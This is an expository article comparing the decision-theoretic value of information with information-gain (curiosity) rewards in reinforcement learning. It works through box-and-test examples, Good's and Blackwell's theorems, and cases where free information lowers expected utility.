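# Value of information versus rewards for gaining information

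## Information as a means and information as a reward

In decision theory, the value of information is the increase in expected utility from choosing after learning something instead of before. Information is valued here as a means to a better choice. A doctor orders a blood test because the result may change the treatment, and if no result could change it, the test is worth nothing to the patient. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, many researchers instead reward the program for learning itself, whether or not anything later depends on what it has learned.

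Philosophers say that a thing has instrumental value for an agent (anything that chooses actions) if the agent values it as a means to something else, and terminal value if the agent values it for its own sake. The philosopher Skyrms begins *The Value of Knowledge* by suggesting that knowing may be better than not knowing because knowledge is an end in itself, but that people also seek knowledge to make good decisions. From outside, the two motives can be hard to tell apart because both lead an agent to read, measure and experiment.

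### Two boxes and a test

A prize of 10 units lies in one of two boxes, and an agent may open only one. The agent believes the prize is in the left box with probability 0.6 and in the right box with probability 0.4. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and here it equals the number of units the agent collects. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for opening the left box and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for opening the right, so an agent that maximizes expected utility opens the left box.

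Now suppose a perfect test can show where the prize is before the agent chooses. The agent then opens the box the test indicates and collects 10. Its expected utility rises from 6 to 10, so the value of information is 4. The agent should take the test if it has to give up less than 4 units for it, and refuse if it has to give up more. All of the gain comes from cases where the test points to the right-hand box, because when it points to the left-hand box, the agent opens the box it would have opened anyway.

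Most real tests are sometimes wrong, so the agent needs a rule for revising its beliefs. In Bayesian updating, the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a test names the correct box 80% of the time, wherever the prize is. It will name the left box with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If it does, the probability that the prize is in the left box rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.857. If it names the right box, that probability drops to 0.12/0.44, or about 0.273, and the agent switches to the right box. An agent that follows the test finds the prize 80% of the time, so its expected utility is 8 and the test is worth 2.

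The same subtraction works for any decision problem. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a signal as the expected performance of a perfectly rational agent that sees it, minus the best expected performance of an agent that ignores it. This value is an upper bound, because someone who misreads the signal will gain less from it. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, the operations researcher Washburn describes a military planning model by Griggs, Parnell and Lehmkuhl that assigns aircraft to targets under uncertain weather. Each plan's score is the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. The best plan without a weather forecast had an expected score of 119.4. The best use of a forecast raised this to 139.7, so the forecast was worth 20.3.

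### Counting bits

Value of information always refers to some decision. In 1948 Claude Shannon introduced a measure that refers to none. It starts from surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit: an event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event of probability 1/8 carries 3. Entropy is the surprise that the agent should expect, on average, from learning the answer to a question, and so it measures how uncertain the agent is:

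H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. For the boxes this comes to 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits, just short of the 1 bit of a fair coin. The perfect test brings the entropy down to zero, so it yields 0.971 bits.

A fallible test only shifts beliefs. The standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new beliefs from the old:

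D = Σ (new p) × log₂(new p / old p)

The KL divergence between the old and new beliefs is zero if nothing changes and grows as the new beliefs move away from the old. Its value after an actual observation is the information gain, which some researchers call Bayesian surprise. Before looking, the agent can calculate only an expected gain, which equals the expected fall in entropy. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses this identity to connect information with decisions.

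The fall in entropy and the KL divergence are equal on average but can differ for a single observation. When the 80% test indicates the left box, entropy falls by 0.379 bits but the KL divergence is only 0.229 bits. When it indicates the right box, entropy falls by only 0.126 bits, because the agent is still quite unsure, but the KL divergence is 0.317 bits, because the agent now thinks a different box is more likely. Weighted by the probabilities of the two results, 0.56 and 0.44, both measures average 0.268 bits.

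Suppose the example also includes a drawer containing a card with one of eight equally likely symbols, and none of the agent's decisions will ever depend on the symbol. Opening the drawer removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty, about three times as much as the perfect test of the boxes. But whatever the card shows, the agent still opens the left box and expects 6.

| Look before choosing a box | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected utility afterwards | Value of information |
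|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 80% test | 0.268 | 8 | 2 |
| Perfect test | 0.971 | 10 | 4 |
| Drawer | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The most informative measurement is not always the most useful one for a decision. Washburn imagines a commander deciding whether to fire at a tank that is probably Red (enemy), with probability 0.9, but may be Blue. Its serial number is as likely to be odd as even. Learning whether the number is odd or even would provide 1 bit of information, and learning the colour would provide 0.469 bits, but only the colour bears on whether to shoot. A commander who chose the most informative measurement would therefore check the serial number. Washburn also remarks that people are famous for seeking information, and even paying for it, when they cannot use it to affect anything, so this behaviour is not limited to machines.

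### Paying for bits

A reinforcement-learning agent acts on a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that it brings in more reward. Task reward, which the literature also calls extrinsic reward, is the reward for what the designer wants done. An information reward is a payment for learning as such, and it becomes a bonus when the designer adds it to the task reward. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the sum as

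total reward = task reward + η × information reward

where η (eta) is a weight that the designer may let shrink as training goes on. Some designers leave out the task reward altogether and let the agent learn from the information reward alone, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes.

Suppose each agent has time for one look before it opens a box. An agent that maximizes expected task reward runs the perfect test, because its expected reward is then 10 rather than 6. An agent rewarded only for bits of information opens the drawer, which gives it 3 bits, while the test would give it 0.971. This agent then has no preference between the boxes, since opening either one reveals where the prize was.

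If the designer adds a bonus of η units per bit gained from the look, the expected total is 10 + 0.971η for the test and 6 + 3η for the drawer, so the agent chooses the drawer once η exceeds about 1.97. If the bonus also covers what the agent learns on opening its box, the threshold drops to 4/3, because an agent that looked in the drawer still has 0.971 bits to gain from the box. The result also depends on looks being scarce. If neither look carried a penalty and time were unlimited, the agent with the bonus would take both, while the agent that maximizes task reward would run the test and be indifferent about the drawer. If opening the drawer reduced reward by a hundredth of a unit, the second agent would leave it shut, but an agent with a large enough bonus would still open it.

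Engineers usually call a reward of this sort intrinsic, a term borrowed from psychology. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes the founders of self-determination theory, who defined intrinsic motivation as "the doing of an activity for its inherent satisfactions". *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* warns that the computational usage differs. In reinforcement learning, intrinsic rewards are contrasted with the original reward of the problem, which the designer of the learning algorithm has to take as given. Not all intrinsic rewards are for gaining information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, separates artificial curiosity, in which the agent is rewarded for learning about its environment, from rewards for reaching novel goals or mastering skills.

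A designer can reward an agent for gaining information without regarding information as an end in itself. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber grants that the real goal of many systems is to solve externally set problems, and that a sufficiently general learner would discover curiosity wherever it helped. He argues for building the reward in because, where task rewards are rare, an agent with limited computing power might need an enormous amount of computation to discover from scratch that learning is useful. This argument assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that it ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

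A designer can add the bonus for wholly instrumental reasons, while the agent maximizes an objective in which information counts for its own sake. That mismatch makes the drawer a practical worry. Caron and colleagues point out that a bonus changes the agent's decision problem, and that a bonus that persists may leave the agent with a policy that isn't the best one for the original task. They want bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. A bonus on the drawer does fade, since a second look at the same card yields nothing, but by then the agent has used its only look.

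### Two traditions

The study of information as a means belongs to Bayesian decision theory. Its central result is that free information, which an agent can have before deciding at no cost and with no side effect on its options, never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Skyrms traces the idea to two manuscript pages by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, then to Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and a short 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected forerunner, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Wheeler records that the rule never to turn down free information is sometimes called "Good's Principle".

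The other tradition also began in statistics. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, adapted Shannon's measure to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Schmidhuber turned the pursuit of knowledge into a reward signal. His 1990 version rewarded an agent in proportion to its prediction errors. This rewards noise, which stays unpredictable, so his 1991 version rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. By 1995 the reward was the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, and in 2005 Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti named this quantity Bayesian surprise. Later systems, such as VIME in 2016, used it with neural networks.

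Some researchers have high hopes for information as an objective. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, a conceptual paper with no experiments, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) suggest that task rewards could become optional for agents that have rich models of the world and explore for information. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, argue that present-day agents built on language models do not yet belong to this tradition. Such agents vary what they try but, in the researchers' view, do not choose actions for the expected improvement of a model of their environment.

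### Where the two measures meet

Tuisov identifies a case in which an agent that values information as a means behaves exactly like one that earns reward for information. In this case, the agent's final task is to state a probability for each possible answer, and its loss is the surprise of the true answer under that forecast. The best forecast is then the agent's own belief, the expected loss is the entropy of that belief, and the value of one more observation equals its expected information gain. Looking in the drawer is therefore the better choice for a forecaster who will be scored this way on the card as well as the boxes.

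With other losses, the two rankings can diverge without limit, even when every bit concerns something the agent has to decide. Tuisov's proof uses an agent that must guess two independent facts. For example, one fact could be the result of a fair coin flip, where a wrong guess brings a loss of 0.02, and the other could be whether an event of probability 0.1 occurs, where a wrong guess brings a loss of 1. Learning the coin's result yields 1 bit and reduces the expected loss by 0.01. Learning whether the event occurs yields only 0.469 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1, ten times as much. Shrinking the penalty on the coin can make this ratio arbitrarily large without changing the number of bits.

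An observation that carries little information cannot be worth much, although a large information gain does not guarantee any value. If the loss lies between zero and some maximum L and depends only on the quantity the agent is learning about, the value of one observation is at most L × √(I/2), where I is the expected information gain in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The 80% test yields 0.186 nats and the largest possible loss is 10, so the test could be worth at most 3.05 units. Its actual value is 2.

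These results apply when an agent makes a single observation and then decides immediately. An agent that plans further ahead may value an observation that doesn't change any choice by itself. If the drawer also held the only key to the room with the perfect test, opening the drawer would be worth 4 units to an agent that planned two steps ahead and nothing to an agent that planned only one.

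## Why free information never lowers expected utility

In a 1967 note, Good answered a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had published ten years earlier. A bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and knows many other things about the race. The fact about the jockey supports one probability that Eclipse will win, and all the evidence together supports another. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied with the theorem that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Torsell explains that Good also applied the theorem to evidence the agent already has, because consulting one's own records is also an observation.

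### The proof

The 80% test of the two boxes shows how the proof works. The prize of 10 units is in the left box with probability 0.6. Each cell below is 10 times the probability that the prize is in the opened box and the test gives the result in the column heading.

| Act | Test points left | Test points right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Open right | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

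An agent that chooses before the test has to pick one row, and the better row totals 6. If it chooses after the test, it can pick the best cell in each column, which gives 4.8 + 3.2 = 8. Picking column by column can never do worse than picking a row, because the agent can still pick the same row in every column.

Good's algebra says this for any number of acts, states and results. Write P(i) for the probability of state i, P(k | i) for the probability of result k in that state, and u(j, i) for the utility of act j there. The table's cells are then

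f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(i) P(k | i) u(j, i)

Choosing now is worth maxⱼ Σᵢ P(i) u(j, i). Since the probabilities of the results add up to 1 in every state, this equals maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k), the best row total. An agent that waits will see result k with probability P(k) and then pick the act with the highest expected utility under its new beliefs P(i | k). Bayes' theorem gives P(k) P(i | k) = P(i) P(k | i), so waiting is worth Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k), the sum of the best cells. The theorem is the inequality between them:

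Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants the highest total income for its citizens. It can impose a single tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that produces the most income there. The second plan can't produce a lower total, since every citizen lives in exactly one state.

The proof assumes that looking at the information changes neither the state of the world nor the value of each act in that state. It also assumes that the agent knows it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow construct cases in which free information hurts because an assumption of the proof fails, as does Schwarz in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

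### The value of a belief

A second proof gives a picture of where the value comes from. Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best act for an agent with beliefs p:

V(p) = maxⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ u(j, i)

With two boxes, p can be a single number, the probability that the prize is in the left box. Opening the left box is then worth 10p, and opening the right box is worth 10(1 − p). Both are straight lines when plotted against p, and V is the higher of the two at each p. V falls from 10 at p = 0 to 5 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 10 at p = 1.

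The maximum of several straight lines is convex, which means a line segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The same holds with more than two states, where the lines become planes.

The argument also requires that an agent's possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to its old belief. After the 80% test, the probability of "left" will be 0.857 or 0.273, and the weighted average is still 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6. If an agent expected the evidence to raise its confidence on average, it would already have reason to be more confident.

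Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to V, it gives

average of V(new belief) ≥ V(average new belief) = V(old belief)

The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with it minus the expected utility of deciding without it, and this difference is at least zero. With the 80% test, V will be either 8.57 or 7.27, and its probability-weighted average is 8. Without the test, V(0.6) is 6, so the test is worth 2. On the graph, this value is the vertical gap at 0.6 between the curve and the straight line that joins the curve's points at 0.273 and 0.857.

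According to Skyrms, Ramsey drew a version of this diagram in his manuscript. He assumed an agent that can adjust its act continuously, so any change in belief changes the best act. His V is therefore curved everywhere, and evidence has value unless it is irrelevant. When the agent has only a few acts to choose from, V has straight segments, and information that only moves the agent's beliefs within one segment has no value.

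### When information is worth nothing

Free information has zero value exactly when a single act is optimal after every result that might occur. If one row of the table has the best cell in every column, choosing the best cell in each column gives the same total as that row. Conversely, if waiting brings no gain, the best row must have a best cell in every column. Otherwise, choosing column by column would give a higher total, because the row cannot make up a shortfall in one column by exceeding the best cell in another.

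Suppose the test of the boxes is right only 60% of the time. If it points left, the probability that the prize is on the left rises to 0.36/0.52, or 0.692. If it points right, that probability drops to 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. The agent is then indifferent between the boxes, so opening the left one is still optimal. No result makes switching strictly better, so the test has zero value, although it provides 0.028 bits of information. Torsell's condition for zero value, that the whole set of optimal acts be the same for every result, is therefore slightly too strict. Here the set is {left} after one result and {left, right} after the other, and the value is still zero.

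| Accuracy of test | P(left) if it points left | P(left) if it points right | Expected information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.692 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.778 | 0.391 | 0.114 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.857 | 0.273 | 0.268 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.931 | 0.143 | 0.512 | 3 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.971 | 4 |

Above 60%, each further percentage point of accuracy adds a tenth of a unit. Below it, the agent's initial lean towards the left box outweighs anything the test can show. (A test that was right less than 40% of the time would become useful again, because the agent could do the opposite of what it indicated.)

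### The value of a sample

Statisticians apply the same calculation to data not yet collected. Before approving or rejecting a treatment, a drug regulator might ask what a trial with 100 patients would be worth. For each possible set of results, the regulator works out its new beliefs and the best decision under them. It then averages the expected utilities of those decisions, weighting each set of results by its probability, and subtracts the expected utility of deciding now. The difference is the expected value of sample information. Exact calculation is rarely practical, so analysts usually simulate many trials and average over them.

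Tests can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. One 60% test of the boxes is worth nothing, but two independent ones are together worth 0.48 units. The agent starts with odds of 3 to 2 on the left box, and each result multiplies or divides those odds by 3/2. One "right" result only makes the odds even, but two in a row make the right-hand box the better choice. A third test adds no value, because one more result can't by itself give "right" a lead of two over "left" if it didn't already have one. Four tests are worth 0.83 units and ten are worth 1.53. The value stays below the perfect test's 4 units however many tests the agent runs.

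An agent that assessed these tests one at a time would never pay for the first, however cheap it was. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* reports a general result of this kind that Radner and Stiglitz published in 1984. The first small amounts of information may add very little value, so a buyer's demand can jump from zero to a sizeable quantity as the price falls.

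### Which of two experiments is better

The theorem so far compares a test with no test. To compare one test with another, the statistician David Blackwell described an experiment by the probability of each result in each state of the world. One experiment is a garbling of another if someone could produce its results by adding noise to the other's results, without knowing anything further about the state. The 60% test is a garbling of the 80% test because randomly reversing the 80% test's result one time in three gives a result that is correct with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

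Blackwell's theorem says that experiment A is at least as good as experiment B for every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and utilities, exactly when B is a garbling of A, meaning that B's result is A's result with noise added. One direction is easy to prove, since anyone who has A's result can add the noise themselves and act as they would have on B, so A can't be worth less.

To prove the other direction, suppose B is not a garbling of A. The tables of probabilities that garbling A can produce form a convex set, and B's table lies outside it, so a flat surface separates B's table from the set. Dividing the surface's coefficients by the prior probabilities of the states gives the utilities for a decision problem in which each act is to announce one of B's possible results. In that problem, announcing B's actual result gives higher expected utility than any use of A.

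In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved the easy direction in general and the converse for two states, and wrote that the general case of the converse was open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and extended the result to infinitely many outcomes.

The 1951 paper also connects the comparison to convex functions. A is at least as informative as B exactly when every continuous convex function of the agent's new beliefs has at least as high an average under A. A more informative experiment spreads the agent's possible beliefs further from the prior while keeping their average the same. With the 80% test, the probability of "left" ends at 0.273 or 0.857; with the 60% test, it ends at 0.5 or 0.692, inside that range. Since V is convex for every decision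 problem, the extra spread never lowers expected utility. Good's theorem is a special case, because a test that always gives the same result is a garbling of every experiment.

### Why bits cannot replace this order

Blackwell's order is partial, so many pairs of experiments have no ranking that all decision-makers share. Expected information gain, measured in bits, ranks every pair. It never contradicts Blackwell's order, because garbling an experiment cannot increase its expected information gain. But for pairs that Blackwell's order leaves unranked, some decision-makers would do better with the experiment that yields fewer bits.

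A test that reveals the prize's location 60% of the time and otherwise gives no result provides more information than the 90% test (0.583 bits compared with 0.512) but is worth less. An agent that uses it finds the prize with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, compared with 0.9 for an agent that uses the 90% test. This makes it worth 2.4 units, while the 90% test is worth 3.

Now suppose opening the wrong box loses the agent 1,000 units, and the agent may choose not to open any box. No result of the 90% test would justify the risk of opening one, so the test's value falls to zero. The test that sometimes gives no result is worth 6 units, because any result it does give is correct.

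The test that is sometimes blank yields more bits than the 90% test for any prior short of certainty, but it is still the worse test for some decisions. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) note in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that an experiment that yields more information under every prior is not necessarily better.

They also construct a case in which a signal with no value carries more than twice as many bits as a useful one. The three possible states have probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One act yields 1 unit only in the second state, and the other yields 1 unit only in the third. The signal with 0.656 bits is very good at identifying the first state, in which neither act yields anything. The act that yields 1 unit in the second state remains optimal whatever this signal shows, so expected utility stays at 3/8. The signal with 0.311 bits identifies the second state more often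 and raises expected utility to 1/2.

Tests that carry the same number of bits can also differ in value. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) works through an example from Rauh and colleagues with two equally likely states and two tests. One test always identifies the first state but misses the second 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. Identifying the first state earns 2 units and identifying the second earns 1. The first test gives an expected utility of 1.45 and the second gives 1.40, because the second test's errors occur in the state that is worth more to identify.

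Two buyers may disagree about which test is better. In an exercise from QuantEcon, two tests each give 0.311 bits of information about an event with a 50% chance of happening. The first sometimes rules the event out for certain, and the second sometimes confirms it for certain. A buyer can use either test before deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens. If the ticket costs 0.2 units, the first test is worth 0.05 units and the second is worth nothing, because the buyer would buy the ticket whatever the second test showed. If the ticket costs 0.6 units, the first test is still worth 0.05 units, but the second is worth 0.10.

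Ranking experiments by bits assumes that V is minus the entropy. That is the right V for a forecaster whose loss is surprise, but for other decisions V bends at different beliefs.

### Evidence that is not certain

Good's proof treats learning as finding out for certain which result occurred, but experience is often vaguer. A glance into a dim room might leave an agent 90% confident, or only 30% confident, that the prize is on the left, without any statement it could identify as what it had learned. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which he called probability kinematics. Under this rule, experience changes the probabilities of a set of mutually exclusive propositions, while the probabilities of everything else, given each of those propositions, stay the same. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which one of the propositions ends up with probability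 1.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents that learn in this way. In Skyrms's sketch of the argument, the trick is to treat the agent's own final belief as if it were the result of the experiment. This works if the agent regards the coming change as genuine learning, which Skyrms expresses as condition M:

P(q | final belief will be p\*) = p\*(q)

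In words, given that it will end up 90% confident of something, the agent's confidence in it now is 90%. Suppose the glance is equally likely to leave the agent's confidence at 0.9 or 0.3. The average is 0.6, as condition M requires. V will be 9 or 7, which averages 8, so this glance is worth 2 units, the same as the 80% test.

Skyrms then drops Jeffrey's rule as well. Condition M implies that final beliefs average to present ones, and V is convex as before, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of V after the change of belief is at least its present value. The argument does not depend on what causes the change, so it covers an agent whose beliefs change only through thinking. It does not cover Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are harmless and has no reason to trust that belief.

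Skyrms also gives a reason to accept condition M. If there are finitely many possible final beliefs, an agent that violates M can make a series of bets, each of which it considers fair at the time, that together are certain to lose money. If an agent satisfies M throughout an infinite series of observations, its beliefs converge with probability 1, and the theorem holds for a choice based on its limiting beliefs.

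### Expectation and outcome

An agent can still end up worse off by using free information than by ignoring it. Ahmed and Salow make this point with a racing tip, which may mislead even though listening to it is better in expectation. With the 80% test, there is a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 probability that the prize is on the left but the test points right. The agent then switches to the right-hand box and loses 10 units it would otherwise have had. With probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, the prize is on the right and the test points right, so the agent switches and gains 10. In the remaining 56% of cases, the test makes no difference. The average gain is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2, which is the value of the test.

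A ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of paying 1,000,000 units has an expected value of 1, and checking the number will almost certainly reduce that to zero. This bad news does the holder no harm, because the ticket had lost before anyone looked. If collecting the prize requires a trip that costs half a unit, checking first is worth nearly half a unit, because it almost always saves the trip.

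Hosiasson's 1931 paper, as Torsell reconstructs it, contains one argument about expected gains and another about actual gains. The second argument assumes that the probabilities guiding a bettor's choices match how often events occur. If they do, a bettor with more evidence actually gains at least as much over a series of bets as one with less. If the prize is on the left in exactly 60 of 100 rounds, and the test is right in 80% of the rounds of each kind, an agent that follows the test collects 800 units and an agent that always opens the left box collects 600.

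## Conditions under which free information can hurt

Good's proof that free information never lowers expected utility rests on six assumptions:

- Looking does not change the probabilities of the states, which include what other agents will do.
- Looking does not change the utility of any act in any state.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization, another name for Bayesian updating.
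- The possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, and the agent can always tell which one it has.
- The agent gives each event a single probability.
- The agent ranks acts by expected utility.

Each assumption has counterexamples. In some, refusing free information is clearly rational, while in others philosophers disagree about whether the refusal is due to the agent's situation or to how the agent makes decisions.

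### Other agents react to what one knows

A game from Martin Osborne's textbook shows how knowledge can hurt the player who has it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* and SIPTA's lecture notes *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022) both discuss it. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left, Middle or Right. Two states are equally likely, and at first neither player knows which one holds. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

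| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If Row plays Top, Column gets 0.2 from Left and an average of 0.15 from either Middle or Right. If Row plays Bottom, Column gets 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from either of the others. Column therefore plays Left whatever it expects Row to do. Row can work this out and plays Bottom, so both players receive 2.

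If Column instead learns the state before choosing, and Row knows this, Column's best choice is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, again whatever Row does. Bottom then gives Row 0 and Top gives Row 1, so Row plays Top. Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and Column's from 2 to 0.3. Each outcome is the only Nash equilibrium of its game, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

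Row's reaction harms Column. If a is the probability that Row plays Top, Column expects 2 − 1.8a without the information and 3 − 2.7a with it, which is 50% more. So the theorem holds for any fixed a, and a Column that learned the state in secret would get 3, because a would stay at 0. But when Row knows that Column is informed, a rises to 1. Leonard Savage, whom Wheeler quotes, defended free information by arguing that a person can always ignore an observation. Column can ignore the information, but Row has no reason to expect that, because an informed Column always does better by using it.

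Wheeler compares the game to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Customers who know that a dealer can tell good cars from bad may refuse to pay the price of a good one, and trade in good cars stops. A warranty avoids this problem, which also wouldn't arise if the dealer knew as little as the customers.

Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues also mention games in which moving first is an advantage and the second mover loses by seeing the first move. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price of their product is 12 minus their combined output. If they choose simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the first firm knows that the second will see its output before choosing, the first produces 6, the second's best response is to produce 3, and the second earns only 9.

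Refusing information is rational in all these games, provided the other players can see the refusal and believe it. Whether free information can hurt a player depends on the players having some interests in common or some ability to commit themselves. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, extra information never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff, because the player's old strategy still guarantees as much as before.

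### Looking changes the state or its value

Free information can also hurt a lone decision-maker if the act of observing changes the odds. Osborne's claim that a lone decision-maker cannot be worse off with more information fails in this case. SIPTA gives a toy example in which an agent earns 1 unit for correctly guessing which of two states holds. The likelier state has probability 0.75, so the expected reward for guessing now is 0.75 units. The agent could first observe a variable unrelated to the states, but deciding to observe it lowers that probability to 0.6. The agent would still guess the same state, and its expected reward would fall by 0.15 units. A naturalist who walks up to a nest to check whether the bird is in faces a similar decision, because the approach may scare the bird away.

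Gaining information can also change what the outcomes are worth. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, imagine someone choosing between taking a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express* when a friend offers to name the murderer. Accepting would spoil the novel. They argue that such information isn't free in Good's sense, because it makes one of the options worse. The person is right to refuse, and refusing doesn't contradict the theorem. The same goes for someone who avoids a test result because bad news is painful in itself.

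### Doubts about one's own updating

Good's proof requires that the agent will conditionalize and, as Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information*, that it is certain it will. In his first example, a fair coin is to be tossed twice, and Ann may bet on the second toss. A bet on either side wins 1 or loses 2, so its expected value is −0.5, and she would rather not bet. She may look at the first toss before deciding. The tosses are independent, but she gives probability q to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads on the first toss would make her 90% confident of tails on the second. She would then accept a bet that she now values at −0.5. Looking therefore has an expected value of −q/2 for her.

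In Neth's second example the information is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after one head Ann ought to give another head a probability of 2/3. She can make a small bet that wins or loses 1, make a large one that wins 2 or loses 10, or not bet at all. If she updates correctly she will make the small bet, worth 1/3. If she overreacts to the first toss she will make the large one, which by her present lights is worth −2. The value of looking is

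(1 − q)/3 − 2q

and it turns negative once q exceeds 1/7. (Neth has the overreacting Ann end up exactly 90% confident, which leaves the two bets tied, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) At q = 0.05 looking is still worth about 0.22.

To handle such cases, Neth redefines the value of information. Good's formula evaluates a later choice using the beliefs the agent will have when choosing, whereas Neth's uses the agent's present beliefs. The two formulas give the same value when the agent is certain to conditionalize. Assuming that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to which act is actually best, Neth proves that any positive probability of failing to conditionalize makes free information harmful in at least one possible decision problem, and that doubt about updating never raises the value of information.

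Neth argues that such doubt need not be a fault, since it would be odd for rationality to require certainty about an empirical matter, such as whether one will suffer a stroke. An agent that gave its own future errors zero probability could also never learn, by conditionalizing, that it was prone to them. Neth uses the idea to explain why teachers grade without seeing names (they expect to give a student's earlier marks too much weight) and why a patient may skip a blood test (they fear reading a trend into random fluctuation).

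Ann's refusal is rational because she, like Ulysses before he hears the sirens, distrusts the beliefs she would come to hold. The mistake she fears would be irrational, but she may never make it.

### Evidence the agent cannot identify

An agent can also conditionalize perfectly and still be misled in a direction it could have predicted. Das's *The Value of Biased Information* derives this from evidence externalism, the view that a person's evidence can include facts about the outside world as well as how things seem. Suppose an agent is about to look at a wall. It is 99% confident that the wall is red and gives a 1% chance that the wall is white under a red light. If a falsehood can count as evidence, the agent's evidence will be "the wall is red" in either case, and its confidence that the wall is red will rise to 1. Before looking, it prefers a sure 0.995 units to a bet that pays 1 if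 the wall is red. After looking, it will take the bet, which is worth 0.99 by its present beliefs, so looking lowers its expected payoff by 0.005.

An externalist can block this by holding that only truths are evidence. An agent fooled by the light then lacks the evidence that the wall is red, though it can't tell that this evidence is missing, and its confidence stays at 0.99. Das answers with a case in which the agent is 0.99 confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. It gives a probability of 0.005 to a white sandalwood wall under red light and 0.005 to a red wall of ordinary wood smeared with perfume, and it knows that at most one of its senses will be fooled. If the light fools it, the agent still learns by smell that the wall is sandalwood. That rules out the perfumed wall and raises its confidence to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If the perfume fools it, its confidence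 rises by the same amount, and if neither does, it rises to 1.

The convexity proof that free information cannot hurt requires the agent's possible new beliefs to average to its old one, but here its confidence will go up whatever happens. The agent prefers a sure payment of 0.9925 to the bet before looking and prefers the bet afterwards, so looking lowers its expected payoff by 0.0025.

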